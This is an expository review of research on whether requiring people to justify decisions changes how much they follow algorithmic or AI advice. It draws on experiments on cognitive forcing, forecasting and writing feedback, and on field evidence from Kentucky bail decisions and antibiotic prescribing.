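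*Check the box!* suggests two other explanations. The first is that participants were told they were responsible for "the selection decision", which may have made them feel accountable for the result, whereas earlier research had found that people perform better when they answer for how they decide. This is only partly convincing, because participants were also told, in the next sentence, that they would be asked about their reasoning. The second is that participants in psychology experiments already expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt responsible too. If so, the groups differed less than the instructions suggest. In many laboratory studies, the same problem would make accountability look less effective than it is.

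A trial running until December 2027 may show which part of a message about responsibility matters. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to ask about 400 online participants to forecast demand for products, most of them with an AI tool's help. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a team of analysts is. The main measure is how much weight participants give the tool's advice. A second experiment of the same size separates three meanings of "accountability" in a company: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The trial studies accountability for the AI's mistakes, which is narrower than accountability for one's own reasoning. The two kinds need not have the same effect, because someone who can pass the blame to the analysts has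 less to lose by following the tool.

### Accountability without a recommendation

An experiment at Arizona State University tried to create accountability without an authority figure in the room, using an AI that acted as a partner instead of an adviser. Wilkins (2019) describes the experiment in detail in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, and León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) published the results in a journal as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*.

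Forty participants from a student subject pool played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and an AI agent ran another. Treating a patient took a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and staff were limited. Each side could lend staff to the other, and the agent shared about as freely as the human had shared with it. Busy periods alternated between the two hospitals every four minutes, so each side could sometimes spare staff and sometimes needed help.

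Half the participants read during training that an expert would interview them after the game and ask them to justify their strategies. The others heard that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting data. To make this believable, the researcher left an unplugged drive in plain sight by the computer and posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

| | Expected an interview | Told that nobody was recording |
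|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the AI agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the AI agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

People who expected an interview lent the agent about 50% more staff, and treated fewer patients themselves while the agent treated more. All three differences were statistically significant. The total number of patients treated at the two hospitals barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. León and colleagues also report that people who expected an interview took longer to decide. This fits the idea that accountability makes people think harder, but here the extra thought had no clear benefit for the two hospitals combined.

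Wilkins interprets the extra sharing as a sign that accountable participants cared more about the system as a whole. They may also have chosen a strategy that would sound good in an interview. "I helped the other hospital when it was full" is easier to defend to an expert than "I kept my nurses", regardless of how sharing affects the number of patients treated. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

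The study also can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of being recorded. The control group believed that nobody would see what they did, which is unusual for people working with an AI system. A group that knew the computer was saving its data but expected no interview would have shown how much the interview added. The question meant to measure accountability doesn't separate them either. It asked how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions, and those who expected an interview felt slightly less prepared (5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale), but the difference wasn't significant. People naturally feel unprepared when they learn that an expert will question them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that they felt unaccountable.

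The experiment adds evidence that expecting an interview can change how people deal with an AI system when no authority figure is supervising them, and here the change was in the AI's favour. However, the agent never recommended anything, so participants had no advice to check or resist.

### When advice fits a stereotype

People can also check selectively, accepting an algorithm's answer when it matches what they already believed and scrutinising it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. This matters most in public administration, where officials may be quicker to accept a warning about someone from a group they already distrust.

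*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports survey experiments that tested for this pattern. Among 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it agreed with a stereotype about the person concerned, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. That test came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The civil servants may have become wary because the scandal had taught them what such an algorithm can get wrong, or because they expected to be held more accountable for their own decisions.

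Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test the effect of accountability in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They repeat the earlier survey experiment, but randomly assign participants either to be held accountable, starting before they decide, or to a control group. They hypothesize that accountable people will distinguish less between advice that fits a stereotype and advice that doesn't. The abstract gives no results.

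Results would support the hypothesis only if accountability reduced agreement with stereotyped advice more than agreement with other advice. Detecting that difference requires a large sample, as in the four-group tests of justification, and participants who show the bias. The civil servants in the earlier study did not show it.

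## How could giving reasons weaken the pull of an algorithm's answer?

People who have to give reasons might follow an algorithm less because they have worked out a better answer of their own, because they just feel surer of the answer they already had, or because they have checked the algorithm's answer and found a mistake. These three possibilities have different effects on accuracy, and a simple formula from research on advice-taking helps to tell them apart.

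### The final answer as a weighted average

The formula treats a person's final estimate as an average of their own estimate and the advice, where w is the weight on advice:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The best weight depends on how precise each estimate is. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error, so halving the typical error makes an estimate four times as precise. If the person's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the final estimate is most accurate when

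w = precision of advice ÷ (precision of advice + precision of own estimate)

Suppose a person's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 20 units and an algorithm's is 10. The precisions are 1/400 and 1/100, so the ideal weight on the algorithm's answer is 0.8, which gives a typical final error of about 9 units. A weight of only 0.3 gives about 14.

People usually give advice too little weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate, drawn at random, and answered again, with a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The advice came from people like themselves, so giving it a weight of about 0.5 would have been right on average. They gave it 0.27 on average, and 28 of the 30 students were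 below 0.5. This lost them only a modest amount of accuracy. If two estimates are equally precise and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.27 cuts the typical error by 22%, compared with 29% for equal weights.

*Context of advice* points out that when the adviser is better than the person, even weighting their estimates equally gives the advice too little weight. The formula also describes averages better than individual decisions. According to *Seeking advice*, people only sometimes combine their own estimate with the advice.

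### Three ways that reasons could reduce influence

| What having to give reasons does | First estimate | Weight on good advice | Weight on bad advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people gather more evidence | More accurate | Same or lower | Same or lower | More accurate |
| Makes people feel surer | Unchanged | Lower | Lower | Less accurate, unless they had followed the advice too closely |
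| Makes people check the advice | Unchanged | Same or higher | Lower | More accurate |

**Gathering more evidence.** In the example, a person who studies the facts more carefully might cut their typical error from 20 units to 10, which lowers the ideal weight on the advice from 0.8 to 0.5. Even if they keep the weight at 0.3, the advice has less influence, because a better estimate usually lies closer to it. The typical gap between the two shrinks from 22 units to 14, so the advice moves their estimate by about 4 units instead of 7. Their typical final error drops from 14 to 8.

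This explanation fits Jones, Brown and Wheeler's finding that people without a decision aid performed better when they had to justify every choice. It also fits *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, an experiment by Tetlock and Kim (1987) in which participants read people's answers to a personality test and predicted their behaviour. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their responses formed more complex impressions and predicted more accurately than those who didn't have to justify anything. But the effect is not reliable, since *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no gain in accuracy from a similar requirement.

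Giving reasons could make people surer of their own answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give others' opinions less weight than their own. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Having to write those reasons down could make it seem better supported still, especially when an algorithm shows only a number. If this halved the weight on the advice in the example from 0.3 to 0.15 without improving the person's own estimate, the typical final error would rise from 14 units to 17.

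The explanation is plausible but not settled. Liberman et al. (2011) note that others attribute the discounting of advice to overconfidence in one's own ability. Under either explanation, people who feel surer should follow advice less, and they did in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where 27 participants disagreed with an AI in 206 trials. The more confident they had been in their first answer, the less often they switched to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the five-point confidence scale, someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level would have a 37% chance at the next. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so better first answers don't explain the pattern.

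However, there is little evidence that having to give reasons makes people more confident. It lowered confidence in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, and in Tetlock and Kim's experiment it brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

People who check the advice can follow it closely when it passes the check and ignore it when it doesn't. Suppose the advice is exactly right in three cases out of four and off by 60 units in the fourth. Someone whose own estimates are typically off by 20 units, and who always gives the advice a weight of 0.6, has a typical error of about 20. If they instead give right advice a weight of 0.8 and wrong advice a weight of 0, their average weight is still 0.6, but their typical error falls to about 11.

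The best evidence that giving reasons makes people check the advice is the writing experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed AI suggestions but no fewer sound ones. If they had only become surer of their own drafts, they should have rejected more of both. The reasons they wrote also show some checking, since most students who rejected the illogical interpretation of results correctly identified the error. But checking can only help people reject mistakes they are able to recognise, and the students were less precise about the irrelevant data source and the unsuitable structure, which many dismissed as "unnecessary".

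The flight simulations also fit this explanation, since accountable people verified the automation more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides weaker support from a correlation. People who said they relied more on an AI made less use of the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). Looking at the evidence may have made people rely on the AI less, but people who already distrusted the AI may also have looked at more evidence.

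These mechanisms can operate together. To separate them, an experiment must record people's answers before the advice and include both good and bad advice. Jones and colleagues could see an improvement in people's own judgments because they had a group without advice, but they did not vary the quality of the advice. Tao and colleagues did vary it, which let them see selective rejection, but they had no group without advice.

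### When accountability makes people think more critically

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how accountability affects judgment. They concluded that it is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion and when the audience:

- has views that they don't know
- is interested in accuracy
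- cares how they reached their decision
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

Few everyday demands for justification meet all these conditions. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and resistant to bias.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes three ways people respond to having to justify their views. Those who know what their audience thinks, and haven't committed themselves, tend to shift towards its view. Those who don't know try to anticipate objections, which makes them consider several sides of a question. Those who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. Only people anticipating objections have much reason to examine an algorithm's answer and their own with equal care. Employees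 who assume that their manager favours the algorithm, and haven't committed themselves, may shift towards its answer instead.

Lerner and Tetlock's condition about how people decide comes from comparisons of process and outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this research, including an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which process accountability led to better-calibrated probability judgments, meaning that events people rated as 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

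Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations for why answering for a process might affect people differently from answering for an outcome. The first is that people who answer for outcomes may become so stressed that their thinking grows rigid, while those who answer for their process know they are safe if they follow a defensible method. The second is that process accountability focuses people on how to make a good decision, whereas under outcome accountability they know only that they need to be right. Either explanation suggests that people who answer for their process would weigh advice better, though not necessarily follow it less.

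Outcome accountability can also weaken an algorithm's pull. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) that gave people an explicit rule for making predictions. Those held accountable for accuracy through monetary bonuses were less likely to use the rule and tried to find something better. Relying less on the rule improves decisions only if people can beat it, so lower influence is, on its own, poor evidence that accountability has made people think well.

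Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the advantage of process accountability over outcome accountability in the laboratory carries over to workplaces. In most experiments, people who answered for their process didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to look for one that anybody would accept. Employees usually know the approved method and may follow it even when it works badly. The experiments may also have treated people who answered for their process more respectfully. They were typically told to expect an interview about how they had decided, while those who answered for outcomes sometimes had no chance to explain themselves. Asking people to "help us to understand" can affect them differently from asking them to "justify your views". In Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament, outcome accountability did more for accuracy than process accountability.

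### Anchoring on the algorithm's number

Even an uninformative number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An algorithm's answer is usually informative, but it could also act as an anchor. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) found that people anchored less when they feared that others would evaluate their judgments, and more when they were short of time. This suggests having to answer for an estimate helps people move away from the first number they consider.

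It is less clear whether giving reasons would help with an algorithm's number. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* distinguishes anchors that people generate themselves from anchors that come from someone else. People know that a self-generated anchor is only a starting point, so they adjust away from it, and they adjust further if they try harder. An anchor from someone else instead brings to mind information that agrees with it. In two experiments, paying people for accuracy and warning them about anchoring helped only with self-generated anchors.

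People don't generate an algorithm's answer themselves, so trying harder may not reduce its influence unless they also look for evidence against it. When people estimate first, their own estimate can also become an anchor. Extra effort might then move them further from that estimate and towards the algorithm's answer, which would increase the algorithm's influence.

### Giving reasons before or after seeing the advice

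A third group in Tetlock and Kim's experiment read the personality test answers before learning that they would have to justify their responses. They predicted no better than people who didn't have to justify anything. The warning apparently helps people while they are taking in the evidence, but not after they have formed an impression. For algorithmic advice, this suggests telling people about the requirement before they see the case or the algorithm's answer.

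A drawback of writing the reasons that early is that people may then defend what they wrote. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that commented on people's own reasoning. With both, participants tended to ignore suggestions that didn't fit what they already thought. Some rejected the recommending AI's advice because it contradicted economic news articles they had read, even though the advice may have been sensible in the long run. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel consider people's own opinions a main obstacle to using the opinions of others, and suggest that people could do better by suspending judgment until they have seen the advice.

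Writing reasons after seeing the advice may instead strengthen its pull, because people may find arguments for whatever answer they have just seen. Some of Tao and colleagues' students who accepted the flawed advice about structure repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow, without asking whether it suited a proposal. Explaining an answer can also make its influence last longer. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers misled people about political positions they had taken earlier. The false feedback had an especially lasting effect on those who then explained the position attributed to them.

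Chan and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people resist an AI's influence once they have made some decisions. Participants repeatedly chose whether a donor kidney should go to a patient who would live longer or to one who had more dependent children. The researchers told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but had assigned the assessments at random.

In the first experiment, 91 participants made ten choices, read an assessment saying that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and then repeated the choices. Neither assessment had a detectable effect. In the second, 322 participants either got no assessment or read one before making any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the longer-lived patient in 56% of choices, compared with 45% in the group without an assessment (p = 0.056). The assessment about dependents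 again had no clear effect.

The researchers suggest that people in the first experiment resisted the AI's assessments because they had formed decision rules during their first ten choices. They may be right, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The choices in the first were simpler, because one patient was always the same, and people may have remembered their earlier answers. The assessments in the second were worded more strongly. A third experiment, again with the assessment first, found only a five-point effect of the AI's message about life expectancy, which could easily be chance. The assessments also described people's values without recommending a patient, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about algorithmic advice.

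Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after responding to an AI's rating. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low, based on seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A supposed AI rated the probability as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group gave their own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first and then gave their own judgment.

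| Results for the case the AI got wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Answer was correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 14% | 20% |

The first group judged before seeing the AI's rating, so the 29-point gap in accuracy between the two groups' own judgments measures how much harm the wrong rating did, not whether judging first protects people. Once the first group saw the rating, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%.

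Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright. In the group that judged first, 32 of 74 ended up choosing "medium", as if they had averaged their own view with the AI's. Counting only full agreement with the AI would miss most of its influence.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the witness statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly pointed to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who hadn't. But judging before seeing the rating made almost no difference to the answers that would count in practice, which were those given after both groups had seen it. Of the people who judged first, 31% were correct in all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the rating first.

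### Does answering first explain the benefit?

Anyone who must write reasons before seeing an algorithm's answer also has to come up with an answer alone. If the requirement helps, making people answer first may be enough, without the written reasons. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, meaning any design that makes people think before they can act on advice.

The best-known experiment on this is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to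 change their answer. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately. So they seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad, though they became more selective overall. This looks like a mixture of two of the three mechanisms, checking the advice and trusting it less in general.

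*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* states that Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider why the AI might be wrong. None of their designs did this or asked for reasons, so the experiment shows that overreliance can fall even when people don't have to justify their choices. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first may have worked because it gave people time to think, as waiting for 30 seconds also did. But with fewer than 200 people spread over six designs, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for one of the three.

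In other experiments, answering first gave people little protection from the AI's advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who answered first followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the AI's suggestion from the start. Once the first group had answered, the AI explained why its choice was better than theirs, and the researchers suspect this was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

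In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants answered questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, answering every question alone before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 correct answers they had given, or 46%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42%. Even after answering on their own, they gave up right answers for wrong advice at about the same rate as they gave up wrong answers for right advice.

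Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six kinds of further help. One group got questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion, which is close to asking them to justify their choice. The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), but showing participants the AI's confidence did (p = 0.004). With only 18 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a benefit from the questions. Chen and colleagues think the questions may have demanded too much effort.

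Questions may work better when they replace the AI's verdict. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people were better at telling good information from bad when an AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations or when they received no feedback. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the AI's answer before the questions, and may have used the questions to defend a decision they had already made.

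Making people do more of the work isn't always better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to fill in the rest, as people looked for the shortest path through a network and corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. When people can quickly verify a solution once they see the steps, as in these tasks, helping them check it may be more effective than making them think alone.

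Answering first doesn't seem to explain the benefit Tao and colleagues found when students had to give reasons. All the students wrote a proposal before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the difference between the groups must come from something that happened afterwards, perhaps giving the reasons or taking more time over each suggestion. But writing a proposal doesn't require deciding how to revise it, and students who had first listed their own revisions might have gained less from giving reasons.

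A direct test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the advice, and randomly assign some people in each group to give reasons. It would also need the control for writing time that Tao and colleagues propose. If answering first helps, adding reasons should make little difference to people who answered before seeing the advice. If reasons help by making people check the advice, they should make people in both groups less likely to accept wrong advice, provided that people write about the advice as well as their own answer.

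## When does having to give reasons push people towards the algorithm?

People who must give reasons may look for the answer that is easiest to defend, which is often the algorithm's. They may not have to explain agreeing with it, they may be able to cite the recommendation as their reason, or an AI may already have written an explanation they can repeat. But having to give reasons can weaken the algorithm's influence if people have to examine its answer to find those reasons.

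### When only disagreement needs a reason

When only people who depart from the advice have to give reasons, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose a right answer is worth 60 minutes of someone's time and an explanation takes 15 minutes to write. The person thinks their own answer has a 55% chance of being right and the algorithm's has a 40% chance. The table shows the average value of each choice in minutes, minus the time spent writing.

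| | Keep own answer | Follow the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons needed | 33 | 24 |
| Reasons for every decision | 18 | 9 |
| Reasons only for disagreement | 18 | 24 |

If everyone must give reasons, the writing takes the same time either way, so the person should still keep their own answer. If only disagreement needs a reason, the person does better to follow the algorithm, even though they think it is probably wrong. With these figures, overriding the algorithm is worthwhile only when people think their own answer is at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right (15 ÷ 60).

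Being pushed towards the algorithm can improve decisions or make them worse. People usually give advice too little weight, and someone who overrates their own answers by 25 points would decide better if they had to justify overriding the algorithm. But the same requirement would lead someone who judges the odds accurately to fail to make some corrections that they should have made.

Having to write reasons for overriding the algorithm may also discourage people from checking it. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in one case out of 25, a two-minute check always reveals the right answer, and correcting an error is worth 60 minutes. Checking is then worth 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 minutes per case, slightly more than the time it takes. If correcting an error also means writing for 15 minutes, checking is worth only 45 ÷ 25 = 1.8 minutes, and a busy person will skip it. If the algorithm is wrong in only one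 case out of 50, checking isn't worth the time even without the writing. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the wider problem that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable.

Jones and colleagues found, as expected, that people in the laboratory agreed with a decision aid more often when they had to justify disagreeing. Business forecasters seem to respond similarly. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch note in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023) that Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that forecasters adjusted their forecasts less often, and by less, when they had to explain the adjustments in writing. The requirement could have deterred useful changes as well as careless ones, so we can't tell from the smaller adjustments whether the forecasts improved.

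*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports the best-known trial of such a rule. Over 18 months, the trial tested ways to discourage 248 clinicians in 47 practices from prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. In some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record showed that they had given no justification. They didn't have to write anything if they cancelled the order.

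Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the practices with this rule, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The rule therefore seems to have caused about seven percentage points of the drop in the practices that had it.

However, the software in this trial enforced a guideline that most clinicians already knew, rather than predicting which patients would benefit from an antibiotic. Clinicians may have cancelled orders because they couldn't think of a good medical reason for them, which is how a justification requirement should work. A clinician who disagrees with a predictive algorithm may have a good reason that is hard to put into words, such as an impression of how ill the patient looks. The trial shows that a small demand for reasons can change professional behaviour for many months, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would still override a prediction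 when they should.

### When the recommendation provides cover

When someone is arrested in Kentucky, a court employee calculates a risk score from a checklist and telephones a judge, who decides on bail within minutes. The score runs from 0 to 24, but the judge hears only whether the risk is low, moderate or high. From June 8, 2011, state law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override this by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", which took much less effort than typing a justification.

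Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to measure the recommendation's effect. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered, so having to give a brief reason did little to deter them.

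Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the recommendation gave them little new information about a defendant. But the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. To separate the two effects, Albright first compared defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, which leaves 6.2 points for the law's effect. Albright also estimates that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the cases where they had not, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

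Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 15 points.

If the recommendation didn't tell judges anything new about defendants, it may have changed what a mistake would cost them. In Albright's model, judges care about their reputation and compare two expected costs:

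cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance of detention × blame for detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) if released, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. Money bail would lead to detention half the time, and the judge would suffer 3 units for each detention. The judge then suffers 2 units on average from release and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the state's recommendation and suffer only 7 units of blame for misconduct, the average for releasing the same defendant falls to 1.4 units, and release becomes the safer choice for the judge.

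The model fits the results, but Albright inferred the role of blame from the judges' decisions rather than measuring it. Judges could also see from the recommendation what the legislature wanted, and some may have followed it out of respect for the law. The requirement to give a reason for overriding began on the same day as the recommendations and applied to the same defendants, so the 15 points include its effect too. Giving "flight risk" as a reason takes almost no effort, but having to give one could still deter a judge who sets money bail out of habit.

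Albright also gives examples of people who saw recommendations as protection, or feared departing from them. Observers in New York City courts heard judges say that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist was reluctant to let a student go after an algorithm had rated the student as high risk. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. These examples show that some people do worry about this, but they don't show how common the worry is.

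Albright suggests that a recommendation may also protect a judge's reputation better in some counties than in others. In earlier slides on the same data, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, and that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Asking for a few words of explanation did not make judges apply the recommendation evenly.

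A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The incarceration result may still be compatible with the findings above, because Albright measured the first bail decision, not time in jail. Release without money bail could become more common while the jail population barely changed, for instance if many of the defendants who benefited would have paid their bail anyway. The recommendation could therefore have strongly influenced judges' decisions with little effect on incarceration, which was the outcome the reformers cared about.

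### Does following an algorithm protect people from blame?

Judges may follow recommendations to avoid blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether recommendations protect judges from blame by the American public. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then caused another accident and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

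In the first study, with 2,765 participants, following the algorithm raised blame for the judge by 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone, and rejecting it raised blame by 6%. The researchers had expected rejecting the algorithm to raise blame, but following it to lower blame. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other or from the results for the probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm when its advice led to the death, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

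These effects were small, and neither was statistically significant in a second study with 1,423 participants. The evidence that following an algorithm increases blame is therefore weak. But the second study also found no sign that judges who want to reduce their blame can do so by following an algorithm.

Participants' answers suggest why the algorithm was a poor excuse. Those who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who thought so blamed the judge more. According to Ozer and colleagues, this opinion accounted for about two thirds of the effect that following the algorithm had on blame. They treat the figure cautiously because participants' opinions about the judge's role weren't randomly assigned and may have resulted from anger at the outcome.

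The comparison between following the algorithm and deciding alone closely matches the situation in Kentucky, since the algorithm recommended leniency in both cases. It counts against the idea that the public really forgives judges who follow lenient advice. Albright's explanation could still be right, because judges respond to the blame they expect. They may be wrong about the public, or they may be thinking of other people, such as a senior judge, a journalist or an opponent at the next election. An opponent might run an advertisement saying that a judge "ignored the risk score", while participants in the experiment read a short neutral description. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask judges how much blame they expect and see whether those who expect more protection from blame follow recommendations more often.

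### When people can guess what their audience wants

People also differ in how much they blame an official for rejecting an algorithm's advice. In the second study by Ozer and colleagues, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more for rejecting the algorithm than those with the least trust did. When the judge followed it, the participants with the most trust blamed the judge less, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An official whose superiors trust experts may therefore be right to think that following the algorithm is safer, while one who answers to sceptics has little to gain from it.

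An employer that buys an algorithm, or a legislature that writes the algorithm's recommendation into law, makes its own view fairly obvious, and people may shift towards that view. If they have to give reasons for their choice, rejecting the recommendation means explaining why they disagree with their employer or the legislature.

Quinn and Schlenker (2002), in *Can Accountability Produce Independence?*, found that people who had to answer to an audience with known views conformed less when their goal was to make an accurate decision. This suggests that managers can reduce the pressure to conform by making it clear that they want the right answer, even if it differs from the algorithm's. The experiment concerned other people's opinions, so it is uncertain whether this would work as well with an algorithm.

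Aschauer and colleagues studied how managers respond to advice when they can use it to avoid answering for a mistake. The 143 participants, all managers from German-speaking countries, imagined running a business that made walking aids, and they had to forecast its sales for the next year. They received a forecast, which they could adjust, from either a human marketing expert or an AI. The forecast was the same in both cases, and the researchers had deliberately made it poor by using a method unsuited to growing sales. The managers earned more if their final forecast was accurate.

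Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10% had to write at least 200 characters explaining why. Some could avoid this, however large the error, by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged.

| Average per manager | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, no excuse available | 5.05% | 5.18% |
| Adjustment, excused if unchanged | 2.76% | 5.99% |
| Final error, no excuse available | 16.98% | 16.96% |
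| Final error, excused if unchanged | 18.40% | 16.97% |

Managers with a human adviser adjusted the bad forecast about half as much when following it excused them from writing two or three sentences of justification, and their forecasts seem to have become slightly worse. The exemption did not reduce adjustments among managers with an AI adviser. If managers had only wanted to avoid writing, it should have had the same effect with both advisers. The researchers conclude that managers wanted someone to share responsibility with and found an AI less convincing in that role. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI adjusted its forecast less than those who didn't (4.48% against 6.85%), perhaps because they found it easier to treat the AI as a colleague who could take the blame.

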